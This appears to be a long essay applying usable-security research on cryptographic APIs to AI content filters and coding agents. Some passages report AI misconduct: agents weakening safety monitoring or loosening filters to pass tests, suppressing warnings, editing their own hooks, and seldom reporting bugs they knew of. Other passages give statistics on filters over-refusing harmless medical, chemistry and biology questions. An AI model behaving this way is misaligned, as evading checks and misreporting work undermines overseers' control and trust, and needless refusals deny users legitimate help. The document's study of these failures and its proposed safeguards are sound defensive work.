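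With CogniCrypt, 22 of 24 solutions ran, compared with 8 of 24 without it. By the study's individual scores, 17 of the 24 solutions written with the plugin were fully secure, compared with one of the 24 without it. The time limit of about half an hour per task favored the plugin, since many students couldn't set up an encrypted connection by hand in that time.

These figures leave out eight of the 32 students, who never ran the plugin although the instructor had asked everyone to use the features in its tutorial. Even if all eight had written insecure code, more than half of the students would have produced fully secure code with the plugin available. But the plugin was already installed for these students, and a developer at work would first have to find and install it.

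Some participants who did run the CogniCrypt plugin had trouble connecting the generated code to their own. One generated a working solution but ignored it and wrote a broken one instead. Another mistook the first screen for an introduction, clicked past it and got code for the wrong task. The plugin also raised false warnings about code it had generated.

### Safety advice on a page about something else

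All these studies concern developers who were already working with a security function, or on a task that plainly needed one. A developer building a chatbot may never open a page about filters. Gorski, Möller and colleagues (2021) studied a similar case, the Google Maps documentation, in *I just looked for the solution!*

A web developer who adds a Google map to a site isn't thinking about security. But the site should have a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources the browser may load scripts from and so limits the damage if an attacker plants code in a page. The policy has to allow Google's scripts or the map won't work, yet documentation for such libraries typically doesn't explain how to write a policy.

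Gorski, Möller and colleagues added this information to the official Maps documentation in three different ways and tracked the eye movements of 49 people using it. The participants mostly skimmed the pages for code examples. The time they took to find the security example depended significantly on its position, and its closeness to the example for the map itself was decisive. Examples also significantly helped people write a secure policy.

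I think this is the closest match in the research to a model API. In both cases the provider writes the page, the developer reads it for another purpose, and the main feature works without protection, since a map appears on a site with no policy and a chatbot answers with no filter.

A policy that is too strict breaks the map, which gives the developer a reason to look for the right example. A model call still works with its filter turned off, so the developer has no similar reason to look. This makes the filter harder to teach. Where the documentation puts the example therefore probably matters more for model APIs than it did for Maps, though nobody has tested this.

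Model providers often describe their filters and refusals on separate pages, such as Google's *Safety settings* and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A developer who skims only the page about calling the model will miss these descriptions.

### What the first example leaves out

In 2025, the first Python example in each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google quickstart guides created a connection, sent one harmless prompt and printed the reply. None checked whether a filter had stopped the answer or the model had refused. Providers often revise these pages, so later versions may include these checks.

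The prompts in these examples asked for things like a one-sentence bedtime story, which no filter would block. The examples therefore work the first time, and a developer who builds on them sees a block only when a user triggers one. Depending on the provider, a program that only prints the reply may then show part of it, show nothing or stop with an error.

There are good reasons to keep a first example short. People who can't get a library running leave, as many of Keyczar's users did, and a quickstart exists to give them a working call within a minute. But handling a block takes only a few lines. Here is a version with an invented function, `ask_model`, that returns the answer together with the filter's verdict:

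```python
answer = ask_model(prompt, filter="block_medium_severity")

if answer.verdict == "passed" and answer.ending == "complete":
    print(answer.text)
else:
    print("Sorry, no answer is available.")
    log(answer.verdict, answer.ending)
```

The first line sets the filter explicitly, so a developer who copies it keeps the filter even if the provider later changes the default. It also shows the setting to developers who would never have looked for it.

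A provider could easily measure the effect of the filter line by showing the old example to half of its new developers and the new one to the other half, then counting, a month later, how many in each half send requests with a filter on. The provider can't see whether developers test for a blocked answer, because that test runs inside their own programs, so researchers would have to read public code or run an experiment to find out.

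The quickstart should also show the filter blocking something. The provider could reserve a harmless phrase that its filter always blocks, much as antivirus programs all recognise one agreed test file. Running the example again with that phrase would show the developer what a user will see when something is blocked.

An official example has to be correct in every detail because developers copy its mistakes too, as they did with MoPub's sample configuration. Anyone who copies OpenAI's sample homework guardrail also copies its mishandling of a missing verdict.

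### The reference page and the error message

A reference page is mostly for people who arrive from a search with one question, so each setting's entry has to make sense alone. For a filter, the entry should give the current default for each model, what each value blocks, and what the program receives when the filter blocks something or fails. It also needs a complete example that runs, since study participants with only the official documentation often understood the solution but couldn't write it. Providers should generate the listed defaults from the service's own configuration, because hand-written ones go out of date, as Google's did.

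Any warning should appear in the code as well as in the text beside it. A comment such as "no filter: only for trusted users" on the line that turns the filter off will at least be copied along with the snippet.

The error message needs the most care, because it arrives when the developer is ready to change something. Participants in Acar and colleagues' experiment who hit an error searched for its text and mostly found a working snippet, which wasn't always secure. Someone who searches for a content-filter error will probably find other developers explaining how to turn the filter off. A useful message would therefore contain:

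- whether the filter, a fixed block or a guardrail acted, and whether on the prompt or the answer
- the category, the rating and the threshold that applied
- a line of code that handles the block
- a link to the reference entry for that exact error

The line of code in the warning should show the end user a fallback reply. If the warning suggests a looser threshold first, many developers will paste that in, even when the filter has caught something harmful. Instructions for loosening the filter can go behind the link, along with the reasons for and against. Details of the block should go to the developer's log and not to the end user, who could use them to get past the filter.

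An error message can help only when something has been blocked. A developer who has turned the filter off, or never turned it on, gets no error. This is closer to the case Gorski and colleagues tested, in which insecure code ran without any warning until the library printed one. The provider's client library, the package through which a program calls the model, could likewise print a single warning on the first call without a filter, with the line of code that turns the filter on and a way to silence the warning permanently.

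It could also detect when a program reads an answer's text without first reading why the answer ended, and point to the line of code. Like PyCrypto's message, this would catch only some mistakes, because a program that reads the reason and then ignores it would pass.

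## Does the evidence hold when an AI model writes the code?

Much of the evidence holds, though the typical mistakes have changed. Current models hash passwords even when the request doesn't mention security, which few people did in the earlier experiments. But they still leave out other protections the request doesn't mention, and they copy insecure code already in a project. Nobody appears to have tested how they handle content filters.

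Coding agents, models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop, now write much of the code that calls other companies' interfaces. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work.

### How often models misuse cryptographic interfaces

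*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the Android censuses. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 to write Java programs for 12 jobs, such as encrypting data, storing a key and checking a host name. Each job had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required interface. A static-analysis tool and one of the researchers checked the valid programs for 13 kinds of misuse, including ECB mode and constant IVs.

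GPT-5.5 misused an interface in 36.6% of its valid programs, and Llama in 58.5%, when given only the task description. In 2024 another team found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for the same tasks, so the rate for OpenAI's models has roughly halved. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes with digital signatures or random numbers, but it did much worse at turning a password into a key, storing keys and opening encrypted connections. People using cryptography.io and PyNaCl also made mistakes when storing a key protected by a password.

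The 36.6% is probably too high for code that an agent writes today. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and gave it one attempt at each program, with no chance to compile or test the code. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a coding agent or a newer model.

Models from 2024 and 2025 did even worse. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) collected 240 encryption programs from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*. Only 56 compiled, and 57% of those had a cryptographic flaw. CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose checker, found none of the flaws.

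Whole applications can go wrong in more places. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined, which people had built mostly by prompting an agent. That figure covers every kind of vulnerability, so it is weak evidence about cryptography in particular.

### Protection that nobody asked for

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build a web application in six steps, starting with registration and login. The prompts never mentioned hashing, but all 12 finished applications stored passwords with a sound, slow hash. In the Bonn experiments, none of the 20 students who got no security instruction did so.

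However, none of the 12 applications limited how often someone could try to log in, and only three rejected a one-letter password. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* when they asked five assistants for a login system. Four used a salted, slow hash and one used a plain SHA hash, but none locked an account after repeated failures. Results for short snippets are worse. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports frequent use of plain SHA-256 and some code with no hashing at all.

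A likely explanation is that almost every login tutorial now includes password hashing, whereas few limit login attempts. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) supports this. It compared models' code with people's answers on Stack Overflow and found the models' code far safer on password hashing and checking login tokens but no better on session cookies. If the explanation is right, models will tend to leave out content filters, because the providers' first examples leave them out too.

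Framework defaults also appeared to affect the results. Both of Ong and Vikati's agents passed over 90% of the tests of stated requirements with FastAPI, a Python framework, and about 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of the gap came from six tests that FastAPI's ready-made components handle. Without those components, Claude Code accepted `.exe` uploads in two of three runs, although the prompt allowed only two other file types. With three runs per combination and two very different frameworks, this evidence is suggestive at best. No study seems to have given agents two versions of one interface that differ only in a default.

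### Asking for security

Explicit requests for security work on models as they did on the students and freelancers, though some have side effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote 100 specifications for web applications. Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) built each one twice, once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody checked whether attackers could exploit these problems, and most of the overall improvement was in settings such as security headers.

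The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages each application used, from about three to more than six. It included instructions for protecting passwords and sessions, and the agents often responded by adding logins to applications that had no users. In 38 pairs of such applications, 36 built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 built without it. Serious alerts about vulnerable packages rose from 198 to 344.

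The choice of package explained most of the rise. Of the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, 67 used packages such as `bcrypt`, whose installation tools had known vulnerabilities, and these averaged 5.1 serious alerts. Another 12 used only equivalents such as `bcryptjs` and had no serious alerts. Andročec concludes that a prompt should name the library as well as the protection.

Vague requests for security do little. In Singh and colleagues' test, adding the word "secure" to the prompt led one of five assistants to write code that locks accounts after repeated failed logins. Adding a summary of the US government's password guidelines raised that to four. All five did so when the researchers then told them to check their code against the guidelines and fix it. Each count is based on one program per assistant, and the guidelines explicitly called for a limit on failed logins.

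Asking for secure code may also help less in existing projects, where earlier choices constrain the agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on 186 feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. These tasks may be harder than most to implement securely, and the results date from 2025.

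### Copying from the project and from memory

Participants in Acar and colleagues' experiment copied code from Stack Overflow, whereas agents copy from the project they are working in. Sun and colleagues removed code from a real C or C++ project, at a spot that had once contained a memory bug, and asked an agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version of the task but not in the other.

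Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and the newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also showed the effect. The test had only 20 tasks, all at the sites of known bugs, so the gap in everyday work is probably smaller. The gap was about 8 points when agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones, and poor protection of passwords and other credentials was one of the faults that spread most.

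Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks. Telling them to be careful or to follow good security practice narrowed it but did not close it. In the web applications, telling them to be careful also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code.

When asked afterwards whether their insecure code contained any bugs, three of the agents identified the right one about 70% of the time. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned the problem in its final message to the user in only 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never.

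Models also reproduce old code from their training data. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o mini, on 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries. With a short description of the change, about 75% of the models' programs used the new interface, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. When a model failed to adopt the change, it used the old interface about one time in six.

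Old examples could do more damage with content filters than with cryptography, because of changes like Google's switch of its default filter setting from medium to off. A coding model that learned from 2024 programs may write the same Gemini call today with a newer model name, which leaves the filter off. The code runs normally, so no error prompts an agent to fix it. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

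### Warnings and error messages

No study seems to have tested how agents respond to a warning built into a library, like the PyCrypto message that led most of the developers who saw it to fix their code. An agent that runs its own code would normally receive such a message, so the experiment would be easy to repeat with agents.

Agents can act on feedback. *YUL* (2026) describes hooks, which are commands that the developer sets to run at fixed points in an agent's work. When a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again. In Ashik and colleagues' test, the share of programs that ran rose by about 11 percentage points when models were asked to reason first or to check their own work.

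An agent can also suppress a warning. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents a system that sorts a code checker's warnings into real and false ones, fixes the real ones and suppresses the rest. One way to suppress them is a comment, `//NOSONAR`, that hides every warning on its line. If an agent added this comment to hide a harmless warning on a line that also turned off a filter, the comment would hide the warning about the filter too. A library should therefore require a separate suppression for each kind of warning, and each suppression should name the missing protection.

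### Which documentation helps a model?

Lu and colleagues also gave the models different kinds of reference material before having them write the Java programs. The table shows the share of all attempts that were valid and had no detected misuse.

| Material supplied | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 37.4% |
| API reference pages | 75.6% | 46.3% |
| Official developer guides | 85.6% | 48.4% |
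| Code examples | 89.5% | 76.7% |
| List of known mistakes | 94.1% | 60.0% |

Both models did better with examples than with reference pages, much as people with only the official documentation struggled to write working code. GPT-5.5 appears to do best with the list of known mistakes, but the researchers derived that list from the categories they used for scoring, so the model had in effect been told what it would be scored on. With only 12 jobs, most of the differences between kinds of material are statistically uncertain.

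Many projects also contain a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from typical files of this kind in three Python projects, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that model-written files helped by 2.7% when the researchers removed all the project's other documentation, and that agents tend to follow the instructions in these files. The files therefore seem better suited to setting rules than to teaching agents how to use an interface, though neither study measured security.

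Companies that run their own models can also adjust a model's internal activity while it writes code, which developers who use a commercial agent can't do. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) did this with five small open models in *Many Repairs, One Direction* and raised the share of secure cryptographic choices by 5 to 15 percentage points.

### Do coding agents keep content filters on?

No study appears to have examined whether coding agents add, omit or remove content filters and guardrails when they build on a model API. The nearest evidence is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which reports that platforms for building agents, such as OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules. A coding agent that does only what the prompt asks, as Ong and Vikati's mostly did, would leave them out.

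The copying results also suggest that if one file in a project sets Google's filter to `OFF`, an agent will probably copy that setting when it writes another model call.

Researchers could test both quickly, since Andročec's 400 applications took less than 28 hours of agent time. They could give agents the homework-helper task suggested earlier for human developers, with half of the starting projects containing a call that has the filter turned off. Some projects should also include a test that fails because the filter blocks a harmless sentence. The experiment would then measure how often an agent whose job is to make every test pass loosens the filter, as it might.

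### Who may change a safety setting?

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Developers who use coding agents therefore have to decide which settings an agent may change, and an instruction in a file isn't enough to enforce that decision.

On the Gemini API, an agent with permission to edit the code can also remove the filter. Amazon's administrator-imposed guardrails suit coding agents better, as long as the agent doesn't run with the administrator's credentials. Ong and Vikati gave both agents all permissions, and a busy developer might well do the same.

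A sensible rule would let an agent tighten a filter freely but require a person's approval to loosen one. If the setting is in the code, a hook could block any edit that sets a threshold to `OFF` or `BLOCK_NONE`, with a message that lists whom to ask for approval. The hook runs regardless of what the model decides, but an agent with full access to the machine might be able to edit the hook. Enforcing the rule in the provider's account settings, which the agent's credentials shouldn't be able to change, is safer.

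### What to write for a coding agent

Documentation for agents should be short and specific to the task. This is an example for a project that uses the invented `ask_model` function from the previous section:

```markdown
# Calling the model

Set `filter="block_medium_severity"` on every request.
Older examples leave it out. On current models that means no filter.

Start from `examples/ask_safely.py`. It handles blocked answers,
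cut-off answers and missing verdicts.

Wrong: if answer.verdict != "blocked":
Right: if answer.verdict == "passed" and answer.ending == "complete":

Never loosen or remove a filter, even if it makes a test fail.
Stop and tell the developer which test failed and why.

Before you finish, list every model call and its filter setting.
```

The second line corrects what the model may have learned from older code. The file includes a complete example and a wrong-and-right pair because examples and lists of mistakes did best in Lu and colleagues' test. The last instruction has the agent check the finished work, which helped in both Singh's and Ashik's experiments. It also has the agent state the filter settings in its final message, because Sun and colleagues' agents rarely mentioned problems there. If the project uses a guardrail package, the file should name it so the agent doesn't pick one itself.

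Providers could publish a page like this for each version of their API. They should also correct the code in their old examples, because agents may still find it.

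## Where does the comparison with cryptography break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly over accuracy, because a correctly used cipher gives the right result every time, while a content filter makes mistakes at any setting. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless. So a provider can't pick one safe setting for everyone, as a cryptographic library can by leaving out the insecure ECB mode. But however accurate a filter is, developers can still forget to use it, misread its settings or fail to notice that it has stopped working.

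### No threshold suits every product

PyNaCl can leave out ECB mode because cryptographers agree that hardly anyone needs it. Nobody could reach a similar agreement on how much violence a filter should allow, since a crime novelist's editing tool and a talking teddy bear need different limits.

Cryptography has choices of this kind too, though, and CogniCrypt simplified them with a few plain questions. A model provider could ask who will use the product and offer a few presets, for example for children, the general public and clinicians. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers choose better from such a list than from a scale of thresholds. Experts also agree on extreme cases. No consumer product needs a recipe for a nerve agent, so blocking such recipes with a filter developers can't alter makes as much sense as leaving ECB out of a cryptographic API.

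Developers still have to choose a filter level between the extremes, so clear names matter more for filters than for ciphers, where a library can leave out modes that developers might misuse. An API could also return an error until the developer picks a level. This would keep developers from forgetting the filter and still let them choose the threshold, though many would paste in whatever value the first example contained.

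### Most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

That share is the filter's precision. If $s$ is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, $q$ the share of harmless requests that it flags and $\pi$ the share of all requests that are harmful, then

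$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

The next table applies the same filter to four services that differ only in how many of their requests are harmful.

| Harmful requests | Harmful blocked per million | Harmless blocked per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

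For at least half the blocks to be right, $s/q$ must be at least $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $s$ is the share of harmful requests the filter blocks, $q$ is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and $\pi$ is the share of all requests that are harmful. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this rule to tools that predict violent crime. If 1% of people will commit a violent crime, a tool must flag them at no less than 99 times the rate at which it flags everyone else. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 999, so a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests could block no more than about one harmless request in 1,050.

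A filter with low precision can still be useful. The one in the third row refuses about ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, and a toy maker should gladly accept that. But users notice the wrong refusals. If errors were independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked at least once on 18% of days, and an agent that calls the model 200 times per task would be wrongly blocked at least once in 87% of tasks. In practice, errors cluster by subject, so most users rarely see one, while a psychiatrist's dictation service may see them all day.

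Encryption almost never rejects valid data or accepts forged data. A program with the right key always recovers the text, and a 128-bit integrity code accepts a random forgery about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ attempts. Certificate validation is the part of cryptography most like a filter, because it rejects some legitimate servers. Many developers switch it off, and they have even more reason to switch off a filter.

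This weakens the case for turning every filter on by default, but there is still reason to make sure developers know the filters exist. A developer who turns a filter off after too many wrong blocks has at least made a decision, unlike one who never knew about it.

A developer can also run a check only where harm is likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of its interventions are correct. Limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked, and with it the share of interventions that are correct. The shop with a refunds agent could check large refunds strictly and ordinary messages lightly.

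### How accurate are current filters?

The invented filter above performs better than most real filters did in recent tests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on 1,100 harmful medical queries, such as ones about poisoning and overdoses, and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three filters on 13 public datasets of harmful content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary requests.

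In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised products with general models that they asked whether a prompt was harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4, already an old model, beat every specialised product they ranked.

The last column of the table shows the precision each filter would have if one request in 1,000 were harmful.

| Test | Filter | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
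|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| | Granite Guardian 3.2 | 96.6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Granite Guardian 3.1 | 41% | 10% | 0.4% |
| | Qwen3Guard | 54% | 7% | 0.8% |
| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 51% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | NeMo | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.4% |
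| | Lakera | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4, asked directly | 86.8% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 89.6% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

The medical detection rates are calculated from Li and colleagues' counts because two of their published percentages don't match those counts. OpenAI's 19% is also uncertain because it is based on two wrong flags in 1,000 questions.

These figures probably overstate how often filters block harmless prompts in everyday use, because researchers often choose harmless test prompts that look suspicious. They may also understate detection for some products, because Faulkner and colleagues gave every dataset equal weight. Several of those datasets test for instructions hidden in documents, which a general filter may not have learned to spot.

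Filters for a narrow subject can do much better on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, and its successor refused 0.05% over a month of real traffic. The newer system first screens every exchange using very little compute, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. The first screen can therefore raise many false alarms that users never see. Developers could build their own guardrails the same way.

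### Medicine, law and chemistry

An average over general traffic doesn't show the much higher error rates in specialist fields. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one general exam set, but 26.05% of those in a much harder set. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors, so part of the problem was the filter's limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

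Filters also miss specialist harms. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, so a question about hiding high haircuts is a request for help with misrepresentation. A general filter may not flag it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law. It scored them out of 100 by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. On prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5, Azure's filter 14.1 and WildGuard, a research filter, 84.4. The paper's own filter, trained on specialist examples, scored 93.3.

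The test favours their filter, which was trained on data produced in much the same way as the test questions. Without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3, about the same as WildGuard. The scores near zero also reflect scope more than quality, since none of Azure's four adjustable categories covers fraud or bad professional advice. A developer of a banking assistant who turns on every Azure category at its strictest level may reasonably believe that the assistant is protected. PyNaCl created a similar risk by not providing key storage.

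Versions of the same filter can differ widely. On one set of legal test items in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the first version of Meta's Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless items, the second flagged all of them, and the fourth flagged 87.5%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails flagged 15% and OpenAI's moderation service 2.5%. A low rate on harmless items can mean that a filter flags hardly anything, harmful or not.

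For these fields, a developer has to measure both error rates on the product's own material, which isn't necessary before using AES. A hospital could collect a few hundred real notes, have clinicians write some dangerous requests, and count the errors at each threshold.

### Protecting strangers from the user

Encryption mostly protects a product's users, and a developer who leaks their data loses their trust. A content filter may instead protect other people from those users, such as the victims of a paying customer who wants help with a fake investment letter. The developer hears from customers whose requests are wrongly blocked but may never hear about the fraud, which gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

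Green and Smith's advice assumes that developers mean well and need an easier tool. This assumption holds less well for content filters, though it was never completely true of cryptography either. Instructions for advertising libraries told app developers to allow unencrypted traffic, and the apps' users bore the risk. Many filters also protect the user, such as a self-harm filter or a check on a toy, and the older advice applies to them with little change.

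When strangers would bear the harm, the provider has good reason to keep control of the setting. For example, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If ten requests in a million came from attackers and a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest, only about 2% of its blocks would be right, even if it caught all ten. The filter would still be worthwhile if helping one attacker were worse than refusing 50 harmless requests.

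The cautious filter blocked legitimate users. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test of the launch version, reports blocks on 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. The filter blocked all 15 questions in school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 in maths, philosophy and econometrics. By August, Anthropic had retrained the filter and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, though it still blocked professional work in virology and toxicology.

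Two features of this case have no counterpart in encryption. First, a flagged request normally went to a less capable model, so a mistaken flag did much less harm than a refusal would have. Second, how strict the safeguards should be depended on the user, whereas a cipher doesn't need a weaker mode for trusted customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model sold under two names: Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted security and life-science professionals.

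Taking the setting away from developers doesn't prevent silent failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's weapons filters didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no records revealed the problem. Google's `OFF` setting has the same design fault, since it removes the ratings along with the blocks.

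### The refusals behind the filter

Anyone who steals an unencrypted file can read it, but a model without a filter still refuses many harmful requests. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for this reason, and the medical test by Li and colleagues partly supports that choice. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of their harmful queries, or about two of 1,100, so a filter in front of it could have prevented only those two.

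A filter can even make a model's refusals less helpful, whereas encrypting a file a second time doesn't damage the first layer of encryption. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, and adding Llama Guard 3 cut that to 0.1%. But the score for safe, useful guidance, such as telling someone to see a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter replaced the model's careful answers with a bare refusal.

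But the refusals are much less dependable after a developer changes the model. UltraMedical, a version of the same Llama model with extra medical training, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, while another medical version gave them to 4.8%. A developer who wants better medical answers could lose most of the model's refusals without changing a safety setting. Refusals also vary between a provider's own models. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

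Models also sometimes answer prompts that they can classify as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that a separate check can help even when the same model runs it.

Some badly encrypted data also has a second layer of protection, such as the locations that Google's advertising library sent over an already secure connection. Developers can reasonably argue that another layer also protects against what a filter would catch, if someone has tested it. A developer can test this in an afternoon by sending harmful prompts to the finished product with the filter off.

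The model's own refusals can make it harder to notice that a filter isn't running. If a developer mistypes a filter's name and then tests the chatbot with an offensive question, the model may refuse by itself, leading the developer to conclude that the filter works. By contrast, anyone who opens an unencrypted file can see that it isn't encrypted. To test a filter, a developer has to check the filter's result in the API response as well as the chatbot's reply.

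### A model that changes behind the same name

AES always produces the same ciphertext from the same block and key, so a test that passed once will keep passing. Model APIs don't guarantee this consistency. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes repeatedly asking models questions based on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. Refusals varied between models and over time, and the companies often don't disclose their policies.

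Developers can't always be sure which model answered a request. Anthropic promised to inform users whenever another model answered in place of Fable 5, but professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another safeguard was deliberately hidden at launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes the company's plan to weaken answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and dropped it within 48 hours. A weakened answer that looks complete is the hardest failure for a program to detect, because no error code or stop reason marks it.

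Providers also loosen filters for some new models and tighten them for others. Google turned its filters off because newer models behave better. Anthropic gave the Fable 5.1 cybersecurity filter a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable and could do more harm when it complied. Both reasons can be right, since they concern different harms, but in either case developers can't assume that last year's threshold still fits.

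One large advantage of central control is that a provider can quickly fix a bad filter for every customer. Anthropic's August update, for example, removed most of its mistaken biology blocks. By contrast, Google couldn't fix Android's replaceable certificate check without the risk of breaking existing apps.

Developers can detect unannounced changes by regularly running a fixed set of test prompts. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of a product's ordinary requests, a weekly run of 1,000 typical requests will produce about ten blocks. If a change raises the rate to 3%, the run will produce about 30, too many to be chance. With only 100 prompts, the count would rise from about one to three, which could easily be chance. The set should also contain harmful prompts, and the program should record each filter verdict and the name of the model that answered.

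Test prompts can't show how the filter treats real users, whose requests differ from the tests and may change. Faulkner and colleagues point out that privacy rules often stop operators from reading those requests. They had a second model predict whether the filter's decision was right, given the text and the decision. Its predictions were up to 25 percentage points more accurate than trusting the filter, but the results varied widely between datasets. When they replaced the text with a privacy-preserving fingerprint, the gain nearly disappeared.
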